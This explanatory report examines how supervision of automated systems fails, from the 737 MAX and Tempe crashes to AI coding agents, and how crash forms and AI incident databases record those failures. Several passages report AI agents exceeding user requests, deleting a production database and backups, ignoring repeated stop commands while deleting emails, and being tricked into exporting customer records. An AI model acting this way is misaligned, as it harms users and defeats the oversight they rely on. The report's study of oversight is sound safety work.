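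With experience, people tend to stop approving each step. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study from early 2026 in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal site that summarises the study, this rose to more than 40 percent among users with at least 750 sessions, while the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Experienced users therefore still supervise, but they move from a system that waits for permission to one that acts unless somebody stops it, a distinction found in Sheridan and Verplank's scale. This may be a better use of attention, but it works only if the user is watching and can react before the harm is done.

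Users of AI agents also have more to watch. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using an AI model to classify who made each decision. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert.

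### From trained crews to ordinary users

Wang and colleagues point out that research on supervisory control was mostly about trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas ordinary users give agents open-ended tasks. Some lessons from that research apply to users of agents better than others do.

| | 737 MAX crew | User of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Licences, simulator practice and checklists, but initially nothing on MCAS | Usually none required |
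| Time to respond | Seconds at first, then minutes | Unlimited if the agent waits, perhaps none if it does not |
| Decisions to make | A few, in a rare emergency | Dozens or hundreds of approvals a day |
| Signs of a fault | Several alarms at once | Often one routine-looking line of text |

Assumptions about the supervisor need to be tested for AI agents just as much as for aircraft. A company that presents an approval request as a safeguard assumes that users will refuse dangerous actions, much as Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser. Anthropic tested the assumption about users directly in an experiment, and it was wrong for nearly seven in eight dangerous commands.

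Pilot training carries over less well to users of AI agents. A pilot can rehearse a runaway stabiliser because engineers can describe the failure in advance and write a checklist for it. An agent's failures vary with the task, so they are harder to describe in advance. Experience with safety-critical systems does not guarantee caution either. In a survey of coding-agent users by Wu and colleagues, the 65 who worked on such systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other respondents did.

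Pilots and users of AI agents also face time pressure for different reasons. An aircraft keeps flying while its crew tries to understand the alarms, but an agent that needs approval can wait for hours. Its user hurries because of a deadline, or because waiting wastes the time the agent was supposed to save. An employer can relieve that pressure by allowing time for review, but an airline can't give more time to a crew close to the ground.

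Vigilance research is more relevant to users of AI agents than to the MAX crews because agent users make so many decisions. People tend to monitor reliable automation less closely, which could explain why someone clicking "yes" for the sixtieth time misses a problem. This is a poor explanation for what happened to the MAX pilots, who were fighting the controls and had a great deal to notice. If agents asked for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, users would have fewer requests to read, but someone would have to decide reliably which actions those are.

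Faults are also harder for agent users to see, and closer attention cannot always solve this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had turned approvals off, and in 31, including some of the same cases, the request did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks like an ordinary installation step, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. A user could read that request carefully and still not know that the script would delete a folder.

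## What crash forms and AI incident databases record

Investigators examine few failures of supervised machines as thoroughly as they did the Tempe and 737 MAX crashes. For most, the only lasting record is a form or a database entry, and the person who fills it in is limited to its fields. Police officers, carmakers and database editors use very different forms, but few of the fields concern how anyone was supposed to notice the machine's fault.

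### Police reports

In the United States, most crashes enter official records when a police officer reports them on a state form. NHTSA compiles data on the fatal ones in the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, which has codes for speeding, drinking, distraction, careless driving and other driver conduct. An analyst can attach several of these codes to one driver, which avoids the single-label problem behind the 94 percent figure. But because these codes describe the driver's conduct, they can show that the Ford driver in San Antonio was distracted, but not that the car's monitoring software had classed him as attentive.

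Federal guidelines for police crash forms include fields for a vehicle's level of automation and whether the automation was in use. States can choose whether to adopt the guidelines, and an officer at the roadside may have to rely on the driver's account of whether the system was on.

### The Standing General Order

Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes themselves, under what it calls a Standing General Order. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) described the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement of its kind. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. It covers a crash of a Level 2 car if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if the crash did at least one of the following:

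- killed somebody
- sent somebody to hospital
- set off an airbag
- struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user

The manufacturer must report the crash within five days of learning of it, and must report even allegations it has not verified.

The 30-second window allows for the time it takes to hand over control and for possible confusion about who has it, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the order. The order also covers crashes in which the driver tried to switch the system on and the car refused. It therefore includes crashes in which drivers wrongly believed that the car was driving itself, which a rule limited to systems running at the moment of impact would exclude.

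In other ways the order has become narrower. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, manufacturers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because the car needed towing. Nobody was hurt in the Culver City crash, so under the current rules Tesla would have to report a crash like it only if an airbag went off. Yet the driver and the car failed there in much the same way as in some of the fatal crashes, so it was just as informative about supervision.

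For vehicles at Level 3 and above, companies must still report crashes that end in a tow and many that only damage property. This group includes prototypes even when a safety operator is on board, so Uber would have to report a crash like the one in Tempe under the stricter rules.

### The fields on the form

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly as spreadsheets. The table lists the fields most directly related to supervision. The first field's definition comes from NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), which explains the form used before the latest amendment.

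| Field | What the company enters | What it can show about supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or operator type | Consumer; commercial or test operator in the vehicle, elsewhere, or both; nobody | Who was supposed to supervise |
| Automation system engaged | Level 2, a higher level, or unknown | Whether the driver had to watch the road throughout |
| Within intended conditions | Whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work | Possible misuse, or a missing limit on where the system can run |
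| Narrative | Free text | Whatever the company includes |

None of these fields records the driver's attention or the performance of the monitoring system. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's web page for the data, summarises the other contents as details of the vehicle, the date, the road surface, the object struck and any police investigation. A company must also update its report when it learns something materially new about certain fields. These include the airbags, the damage, the car's movement before the crash and the narrative, but not the driver's attention.

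An entry for the San Antonio crash could therefore show that a consumer was using a Level 2 system when the car hit a stationary vehicle. The driver's three glances at the navigation screen, and the camera's failure to treat them as distraction, would have to go in the narrative.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential, along with the version of the automation and whether the car was within its intended conditions. NHTSA allows no such requests for the rest of the form, reasoning that this kind of information is already widely available from the police and its own databases. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* objected that companies could hide details that researchers and the public need to understand how a crash happened. Companies do have trade secrets, but the time at which a car warned its driver is unlikely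 to be one.

NHTSA acknowledges that companies have sometimes entered the wrong type of automation, reporting Level 2 systems as higher-level ones or the reverse, and says it is working with them to correct these errors. Such an error can affect whether an entry shows a failure of supervision, since looking at a phone breaches a Level 2 driver's duty but not necessarily a Level 3 driver's.

### Crashes that nobody reports

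NHTSA expects about 43 companies to file some 3,704 reports of Level 2 crashes a year. It estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time: one hour from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, an information-systems manager and a lawyer. The NTSB took two years to decide why the two Ford drivers had not responded, so two hours' work by the company that made the car cannot be expected to produce a comparable finding.

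NHTSA calls its crash-reporting order an "early-warning mechanism" for choosing which crashes to investigate, and does not expect the reports to explain why supervision failed. It can demand more information when it investigates. It also uses the reports to judge whether manufacturers have designed for foreseeable misuse. A short form may be enough for those purposes, but it is a poor basis for counting the causes of supervision failures, because in most cases no investigator will add the missing explanation.

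Many crashes don't reach NHTSA. Private owners drive most Level 2 cars, and a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost at once, while others record little about whether the automation was on. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars send more data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

The NTSB made the same problem part of its findings on the Ford crashes in March 2026. No federal rule requires partial automation to record data during a crash, so manufacturers often lack the information that the order tells them to supply. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of reportable crashes. It also asked for their event data recorders, which store information from around the time of a crash, to keep at least the following:

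- whether the automation was available and engaged, and whether the car had refused to activate it
- alerts to the driver
- faults in the automation, emergency braking, driver monitoring and related systems

This would be an improvement, although it might still not capture what went wrong in San Antonio. A recorder would have kept the car's two alerts to the driver if the recording went back 29 seconds. But it would probably have shown no fault in the driver monitoring, which was working as Ford had designed it. To reveal the weakness in that design, the recorder would also have to store the software's assessment of the driver and the direction of the driver's gaze.

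The order has a more basic gap, which better recorders alone would not fill. Companies report crashes, not the occasions when a driver noticed a fault and corrected it. Suppose that 40 faults in a year end in crashes. There may have been 50 faults, of which drivers caught 20 percent, or 4,000 faults, of which they caught 99 percent:

50 × (1 − 0.20) = 40

4,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 40

The crash reports would look the same in both cases, even though supervision hardly works in the first and works very well in the second, where the manufacturer should be fixing the software.

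Some commenters on the renewal wanted NHTSA to collect data on near misses or total distance driven. The agency refused both in May 2026, saying that reporting near misses would increase the burden on companies and that collecting mileage would change the purpose of the programme. It left the order unchanged but plans to make it a permanent regulation, which will give the public another chance to ask for more data.

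### The AI Incident Database and its "assurance" label

The AI Incident Database covers much more than cars. Its editors collect news articles and other public documents about harm involving AI, and group those about the same event under one numbered incident. By June 2026 it held 1,505 incidents. Several groups have designed classification schemes for it, and an incident can have labels from more than one scheme.

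The scheme that comes closest to having a code for oversight failure is also one of the oldest. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, created it, and two annotators classified each incident independently before others reviewed the results. One field is for causes within the AI system. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives these definitions and counts:

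| Label | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator really intended | 45 |
| Robustness | The system operated unsafely because of its surroundings or the inputs it received | 35 |
| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system during operation | 16 |
| Unknown or unclear | | 22 |

These add up to 118, while fields in the same scheme that allow only one answer, such as whether anybody died, add up to 100. Annotators evidently gave some incidents more than one cause, so they could record a failure of assurance as well as a technical failure.

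The annotators seem to have used the "assurance failure" label sparingly. The scheme also has a field for level of autonomy, in which "medium" means that the system makes a decision and a human oversees the resulting action. Annotators chose "medium" for 36 incidents. They labeled only 16 incidents as assurance failures, so at least 20 of the 36 had a human overseeing the system but no label for a failure of monitoring or control.

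Incident 20 in the AI Incident Database, one of those rated "medium", covers crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. It is dated to the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, but the attached articles also cover Mountain View and several later crashes. The annotators recorded that a person was overseeing the car, but neither of the causes they chose, specification and robustness, concerns that person's oversight.

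They may have had a good reason. The field is for causes "within the AI system", and the drivers could have braked at any time, so in a literal sense they could control the car. On that reading, assurance would apply to a car whose brake pedal didn't work but not to one whose driver had stopped watching. An annotator who read the definition more broadly might reasonably conclude that monitoring was inadequate, because Autopilot's steering-wheel sensor accepted about 1 percent hand contact on the Williston trip. The definition does not specify whether "adequately monitored" refers to what a driver could do in principle or what drivers tend to do in practice.

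Grouping the crashes under one set of labels adds to the difficulty because it loses the different causes the NTSB gave for Williston and Mountain View.

### The entry for the Tempe crash

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The entry lists four classification schemes that were applied to it: CSETv0, its successor CSETv1, GMF, and one from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It displays labels only from CSETv1 and MIT, so readers cannot tell from the entry whether annotators considered the crash a failure of assurance.

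CSETv1 mainly covers harm. The displayed labels record the date of the crash and that it involved no "special interest intangible harm", a category for certain non-physical harms, but they do not record the cause.

The MIT labels, which a computer program assigned, do address the cause. They put the crash under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", with the narrower label "Lack of capability or robustness". The field for the entity presented as the main cause contains "AI". Two other fields describe the event as unintentional and as happening after deployment, although the car was a prototype that Uber was still testing.

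The NTSB's official statement of cause names the test operator and omits the software's errors. The entry's MIT labels do almost the opposite, listing the software but not the operator. Neither the MIT nor the CSETv1 labels shown mention the safeguards that Uber had removed or neglected.

The MIT scheme has a domain for human-computer interaction, which covers overreliance and unsafe use, and people's loss of agency to AI. A human editor might well have put the Tempe crash there. But "overreliance" describes what the supervisor did, so this classification would have brought the entry closer to the NTSB's probable cause without recording the employer's part in the crash.

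The free text preserves much more. Six of the 25 articles attached to the entry have headlines about the operator streaming video, and another headline refers to a "handoff problem". The entry also names Uber as the company alleged to have developed and deployed the system. The articles cover both the operator and the employer, but someone who only filters incidents by cause and counts the results will not learn about either.

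These are only two of 1,505 entries, but they describe some of the best-known failures of supervised automation. Their labels mostly record a technical failure and leave out how people were supposed to catch it, so they do not support the complaint that databases simply blame the human.

### GMF and the limits of technical causes

GMF stands for Goals, Methods and Failures. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed it to find the likely technical causes of an incident when the only evidence is press coverage. An annotator works roughly as follows:

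1. Identify what the system was meant to do, such as driving a car or translating text.
2. Look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal.
3. Use those incidents, the articles and expert knowledge to infer how the system worked.
4. Infer what probably went wrong technically.
5. Mark each label "known" if it is nearly certain or "potential" if it is merely likely, and attach the passage that supports it.

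Marking how certain each label is makes sense, and other incident databases could do it too. Pittaras and McGregor first worked through about 12 percent of the database, and in that part known and potential labels were roughly equal in number. An editor could mark an oversight failure as "potential" when the articles contain hints of one but nobody has investigated.

GMF has no obvious place for such a label, because it covers only technical causes of failure. On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known failure is "Generalization Failure", with 68 incidents, followed by "Unsafe Exposure or Access" with 47 and "Lack of Transparency" with 42. A lack of transparency can make a machine harder to supervise, but it is a property of the machine, not a failure by its supervisor.

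A worked example from Pittaras and McGregor illustrates the limit. Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Pittaras and McGregor attribute the failure to biased and limited training data, which probably explains the translation error. But the police also acted on the mistranslation, and better training data would not help them decide when to have a person check a machine's translation.

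GMF could record part of an oversight failure without changing its principles, because annotators can add new labels and a missing alarm or broken stop button is a technical fault. A decision to give one person eight screens is not a technical fault, so it would not fit those principles. The second step, in which annotators consult earlier incidents, might also slow the adoption of a new label because they will find few examples of it.

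### A study of 695 agent incidents

Wang and colleagues, whose study of AI agents included the Kiro outage, tried to classify what happened between the machine and the people around it, which existing schemes leave out. They combined the AI Incident Database with the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy (AIAAIC) repository, which held 2,249 records. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both collections.

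To find relevant incidents, they searched for 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They then read the linked reports and excluded 255 incidents that involved no deployed agent, no actual harm, or no failure between the agent and a person, leaving 695.

They also checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over and found 23 that should have been included. That rate suggests the search missed about 228 incidents in total, so the study probably covers about three-quarters of the relevant ones. None of the 23 needed a new category.

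Their broad definition of an agent includes ordinary chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot as well as programs that write and run code. They rated 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person was involved at each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed.

From these incidents they developed 12 "failure modes", and an incident could have several. The commonest, with 261 incidents, is the agent going beyond what the user thought they had asked for. Six others are closer to oversight failure:

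| Failure mode | What went wrong | Incidents | High autonomy | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people | 152 | 38 | 0.80 |
| Insufficient control | The user could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | 0.85 |
| No timely intervention | The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 | 0.91 |
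| Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | The user came to depend on the agent for support, judgement or tasks | 54 | 5 | 0.81 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Somebody tried to stop the agent or take over, and it didn't work | 42 | 17 | 0.91 |
| Limited visibility | The user could not tell what the agent was doing or had done | 38 | 19 | 0.85 |

The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

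κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 95 percent of incidents and chance would give 80 percent, kappa is 0.75. Across the 12 modes it ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, which is high for judgements of this kind. The two coders had written and revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds, so editors new to the scheme would probably agree less often. Still, the result suggests people can label failures of supervision fairly consistently from news reports.

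The modes fit the four requirements for a successful intervention (perception, attention, time and a working control) quite well. A coding agent deleted the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. The director of alignment at Meta watched an agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process, more than 200 emails were gone. "Operator inattentive" would be wrong for her case, and "technical failure" would omit that her commands to stop the agent did not work.

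### Williston as "dependency"

Lapses of attention fit the scheme less well. Wang and colleagues use the Williston crash as their example of cognitive dependency at high autonomy. The driver had used Autopilot regularly for months and had posted videos praising it. They conclude that the driver's reliance on the system was a habit formed over those months, not "a lapse of one moment".

That is plausible and more informative than "inattentive", but the evidence for the habit is weak. Enthusiastic videos show that the driver liked Autopilot, not how closely he watched the road. The 25 seconds of hand contact that Wang and colleagues also cite are weak evidence of his attention to the road too.

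The label also draws attention away from their main argument, that what a person can see, stop and undo depends largely on how a company has set up the system, because "dependency" describes a change in the user. For Kiro they chose "overextension of delegated authority", which directs attention to the permissions the agent had inherited from an engineer. A comparable label for Williston would have mentioned warnings that a brief touch of the wheel could silence.

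The dependency category also mostly covers problems other than failed supervision. Forty-nine of its 54 incidents involve low-autonomy systems, and many concern people who became emotionally attached to chatbots. Its total would be a badly misleading measure of how often drivers stop supervising their cars.

### Fields that nobody fills in

Wang and colleagues argue that neither collection records the following:

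- the level of autonomy at which the agent was running
- how many actions it had taken since the last human input
- whether there was a point at which somebody had to approve
- whether anybody could undo the result
- who bore the harm

Their claim about autonomy needs a small correction, because the CSETv0 scheme has a field for it. But annotators applied that scheme to only about 100 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and its "medium" level covers both a person who must approve each action and one who may stop it. The AIAAIC team's own taxonomy sorts incidents by nine types of harm, not by what went wrong between the person and the machine.

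The autonomy field alone would provide a good deal of information. In the study, 54 of the 60 incidents in which nobody had a real chance to intervene involved high autonomy, compared with about a third of incidents overall. Wang and colleagues rightly decline to treat such counts as rates for agents in general, because the counts cover only incidents that journalists chose to report. High-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so part of the difference may reflect newer products.

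The fields would be easier to add than to fill in. Wang and colleagues wanted to code autonomy more finely but settled for two levels, because incident reports rarely described approval requirements or how much an agent did in the background. Even for the widely reported Kiro outage, an editor would have to enter "unknown" in a field for whether anybody approved the action.

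## What an oversight-failure code would change

A code for oversight failure would let editors enter "unknown" when a report never mentions supervision. Even that entry has some value, because it distinguishes these incidents from ones that no editor checked. The code described here is an invented example that borrows parts from existing schemes, and no agency or database uses it.

### An illustrative code

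An oversight failure has occurred if someone had the job of watching an automated system, the system erred, and nobody intervened in time to prevent the harm. To apply the code, an editor would take these steps:

1. Identify the supervisor, meaning a person whom the manufacturer, an employer or the law expected to monitor the system at that moment.
2. Identify the error, meaning anything the system did or failed to do that the supervisor was there to correct.
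3. Check that no effective intervention followed.
4. Record which conditions for a successful intervention failed: perception, attention, time or control. Several can fail at once.
5. Record who set each failed condition, such as the supervisor, the employer or the manufacturer.
6. Mark each answer "known", "potential" or "unknown", and give a sentence of evidence for anything not marked "unknown".

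The editor could still add labels for human error and technical failure.

Under the second step, a known limit of the system counts as an error. For example, Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary cars at high speed. If the code covered only malfunctions, an editor would have to leave out crashes in which the driver was the only safeguard left.

In the fourth step, the editor records a failure of time if even an attentive supervisor would probably have acted too late. Suppose Dana, the warehouse supervisor, was reading a message when the forklift failed to slow. If the editor records a failure of attention but not of time, a reader can infer that watching the forklift would probably have helped. If the editor records both, reading the message probably made little difference.

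Perception covers people who look at the danger without realising that the machine will not deal with it, like the Swedish drivers who watched their cars hit a garbage bag. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), which separates a person's act from the conditions behind it, has a similar label, "change blindness/inaccurate expectation". It applies to people whose expectations kept them from noticing or understanding something they would otherwise have seen easily. Investigators are to choose it over "inattention" when they think the person could not have perceived the change.

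The words "known" and "potential" come from GMF, the AI Incident Database's scheme for technical causes. The sentence of evidence comes from the Department of Defense, which requires one for every code and warns investigators that a code probably does not apply if they have difficulty writing the sentence for it.

Hindsight is a problem for any code like this, because after a crash anybody can think of an alarm that would have prevented it. An editor should therefore count a missing safeguard only if someone had used it or asked for it before the event. In the Tempe crash, the missing second operator would count, because Uber's cars had carried one until a few months earlier.

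The definition also excludes cases in which nobody had the job of checking. In one incident that Wang and colleagues studied, an outsider tricked a financial-services firm's AI agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the export required no approval. A firm could therefore keep oversight failures off its record by employing no supervisors. A database would need a companion label, "no supervisor assigned", to cover such cases.

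### Six cases

The table applies the code to six of the events already described.

| Case | Does the code apply? | Failed conditions | Who set them | Other labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Yes | Attention (known); perception (potential), because no alert sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact | Vasquez, by looking down; Uber, by removing the second operator and seldom checking recordings | Human error; technical failure |
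| Williston, 2016 | Yes | Attention or perception (both potential) | The driver; Tesla, whose warnings stopped after a brief touch of the wheel | Human error by both drivers |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Yes | Attention (potential) | The driver, probably by playing a game; Tesla, through weak driver monitoring | Human error; technical failure |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Yes | Attention and time (both potential) | The driver, by speeding and probably using a phone; Ford, by letting drivers set the system above the speed limit | Human error (alcohol and speeding, both known) |
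| Katy, 2026 | Not on present evidence | None identified | Not applicable | Human error (potential) |
| Kiro outage, 2025 | The record is too thin | Unknown | Possibly whoever set the engineer's permissions | Disputed |

The Williston record does not show whether the driver missed the lorry or saw it and expected the car to brake, so the editor can only mark both conditions as potential.

An oversight-failure code would not cover every factor in the Mountain View crash. The flattened metal cushion in front of the barrier made the crash worse, but it had nothing to do with supervising the automation, so it would need a separate label.

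The Katy crash does not pass the second and third steps, because the driver overrode the system and nobody has yet established that the system made a mistake before he overrode it. If the NTSB finds that he was reacting to a mistake by the car, an editor could revise the entry.

In the Kiro case, we don't know whether the agent asked before deleting the environment. If it did, the supervisor's perception or attention failed. If it didn't, the supervisor may have had too little time to intervene. News reports don't support either version strongly enough to code it even as "potential".

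Wherever the code applies in this table, attention is among the failed conditions, and the editor has named both the supervisor and a company. If nearly every entry came out like this, the code would mean little more than "a supervised machine did harm". The entries are alike partly because they are famous crashes in which drivers or operators looked away. Incidents with AI agents would look different, because an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds leaves nobody time to respond, however attentive they are. Still, the similarity is a good reason to try the code on a hundred ordinary incidents first and drop any field that gets the same answer in almost all of them.

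### Whether two coders would agree

A count of oversight failures is of little use if it depends on who did the coding. Cohen's kappa, which Wang and colleagues used for their failure modes, measures how much two coders agree beyond what would be expected by chance.

Suppose two editors read 100 incidents and decide whether the code applies to each. Both say yes to 20 and both say no to 60. They disagree on the other 20, each saying yes to 10 of them. They agree on 80 incidents, so the observed agreement is 0.80.

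Each editor said yes 30 times and no 70 times. If they had handed out those answers at random, they would both have said yes to 9 percent of incidents (0.30 × 0.30) and both have said no to 49 percent (0.70 × 0.70). The chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The editors' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Whether that is good enough depends on the standard. Ergai (2013) describes two in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*. Landis and Koch call a kappa between 0.40 and 0.60 "moderate". Krippendorff, who devised a similar measure, requires at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

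Kappa can also be low when coders agree about almost everything. If both editors say yes to two of 100 incidents, both say no to 88, and each alone says yes to five of the other ten, they agree 90 percent of the time. But they would agree about 87 percent of the time by chance, so kappa is about 0.23. This matters for any rare label, since most of the agreement will be about incidents where the label plainly does not apply.

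HFACS is the best place to look for evidence, because researchers have tested it often and it covers organisations as well as individuals. It has 19 categories in four tiers: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. "Supervision" here means managers supervising people. In the Tempe crash, Uber's managers would belong under unsafe supervision, while Vasquez, who was supervising a car, would appear under unsafe acts. Someone looking for inattentive drivers would therefore get the wrong incidents by searching HFACS records for "inadequate supervision".

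Ergai asked 125 people who had just finished HFACS training to classify 95 short statements of cause taken from real accident reports. In one of them, a captain chose to go on fishing despite forecasts of severe weather. Agreement was 0.79 for the four tiers and 0.67 for the 19 categories, using Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two coders. Individual categories varied a great deal:

| Category | Fleiss' kappa |
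|---|---|
| Failed to correct a known problem | 0.82 |
| Physical environment | 0.82 |
| Technological environment | 0.65 |
| Supervisory violation | 0.53 |
| Inadequate supervision | 0.51 |
| Planned inappropriate operations | 0.49 |
| Decision error | 0.46 |

Three of the four supervision categories rank near the bottom for agreement between coders, probably because they require a judgement about what managers ought to have done. A problem that somebody knew about and did not fix is easier to recognise. The fifth step of an oversight code would require a similar judgement, so editors should record facts where they can, such as "the warning stopped after a brief touch" rather than "the monitoring was inadequate".

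Ergai's coders also had an easier job than a database editor would. An editor has to find the causes in news articles before classifying them, whereas the coders were given short statements, and Ergai had rewritten the ones that confused people in a pilot study. Even so, on one statement only 35 percent of coders chose the most popular category, "technological environment", while 29 percent chose "physical environment".

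People disagree about what such results mean. Ergai found that five of the 19 categories fell below the minimum for reliability but judged the system reasonably reliable overall. The journal version, *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), concluded that HFACS was reliable. *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable agreement, especially after more training. Wiegmann and Shappell created HFACS, so they had a stake in the answer.

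Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that the review had misrepresented three of its sources. In those studies, coders agreed well overall mainly because they all rejected codes that clearly did not apply. In one of the three, *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips had 22 officers code an aviation incident. The officers' average kappa was a respectable 0.75, and they largely agreed about what had not contributed to the incident.

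This can happen with raw agreement because it also counts the codes that neither coder chose. The military version of HFACS that these studies tested had 147 detailed codes. If two coders each choose five and have none in common, they still agree on the other 137, or 93 percent of the list.

In his reply to Burnham, Shappell blamed the 147 codes that the military had added and defended the original 19 categories. That is a fair defence of HFACS, but a new code could run into the same problem, because users tend to want more detail than coders can supply consistently. Training does not always solve this. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011) found low agreement on military air traffic control incidents, even though the coders included both controllers and human-factors specialists.

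Editors who did not write the definitions would probably reach a kappa between 0.5 and 0.7 on whether the code applies, and a lower kappa on who set each condition.

### Counts and retrieval

A code with that level of agreement would be more useful for finding incidents than for measuring how common they are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 incidents are oversight failures, and that editors correctly label 80 of them but also mislabel 5 percent of the other 900, which adds 45. The database then shows 125 oversight failures, not far from the true 100, but more than a third of those entries are wrong and 20 real cases are missing. A researcher can discard the wrong entries by reading all 125, but can't detect them from the total.

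Missing information makes totals less certain still. Suppose editors code another 100 incidents for whether the supervisor had enough time to act:

| Did the supervisor have too little time? | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Yes, known | 15 |
| Yes, potential | 20 |
| No, known | 25 |
| Unknown | 40 |

The true share could be anywhere from 15 to 75 percent. A chart that left out the unknowns would show 35 out of 60, or 58 percent, and look far more precise than the evidence allows. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, expect some of these gaps to be permanent, because even a company that has to report an incident may have lost its logs or never kept any. They also point out that establishing cause means asking what would have happened otherwise, and sometimes there is no way to find out.

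Someone would also have to apply the code to incidents. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 had labels from its newer harm scheme and 188 from GMF. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that no scheme yet covers the whole database. If editors applied an oversight code only to famous cases, the totals would mostly reflect what had made the news. It might be better to code a random sample of 200 incidents thoroughly and publish the unknowns.

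Past experience also gives little reason to think that a new code would change how organisations summarise the causes of accidents. According to O'Connor and colleagues, the US military has used its version of HFACS, which covers several levels of failure, since 2005 so that investigators would look beyond the last person to act. In 2022 the Department of Defense still opened its instructions with the statement that "human error remains the leading cause of DoD mishaps", though a few paragraphs later it told investigators that on-duty mishaps rarely have a single cause.

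The codes can also fall out of use. Burnham reports that in October 2015 the Air Force stopped coding two of the less serious classes of ground accident because the results were unreliable. A count would have been most informative for small accidents, since there are more of them and no board of investigators writes a long report on each.

### Remedies

A code influences what people fix mainly through the questions investigators are told to ask when they use it. The Department of Defense defines "inattention" to include boredom and over-reliance on automation, but tells investigators to select it alone only rarely and to pair it with another condition or with a failure by leaders or the organisation. When investigators find that an automated system created a hazard, they must also look for failures of resources or policy behind it and report the hazard to the office responsible for the equipment.

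These rules would cover much of what happened in Tempe. An investigator could record Vasquez's distraction, the software's delay without an alert, and the managers' failure to check recordings. For a deliberate breach of a rule such as the phone ban, the investigator would have to choose among three codes: a work-around, a widespread practice that the unit had come to accept, or an extreme lack of discipline. A finding of widespread practice would support changing how Uber ran its operation, while a finding of extreme indiscipline would support removing Vasquez. To choose among the codes, the investigator would need something like Reason's substitution test.

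An organisation that already uses HFACS well would gain little from a separate oversight-failure code. The code would only link labels that are now separate, so that a reader could see that the missing alert and the unchecked recordings were both reasons the same fault got through. The AI Incident Database would gain more, because it has no widely used field for such failures.

The Department encourages investigators to consider which codes "best support needed corrective actions". This makes sense when the aim is to fix problems, but the totals for each code will then partly reflect what investigators thought they could fix. Rasmussen described the same tendency in analysts who stop at the first cause they know how to correct.

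European law approaches the matter from the other end, by telling companies what supervisors need before anything goes wrong. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, its published text of the provision, lists what those people must be able to do. It corresponds fairly closely to three of the four conditions in the illustrative code:

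| Condition | What Article 14 requires the system to enable |
|---|---|
| Perception | Understanding the system's limits, detecting anomalies and interpreting its output correctly |
| Attention | Remaining aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on the system's output |
| Time | Nothing specific |
| Control | Overriding the output, or stopping the system in a safe state |

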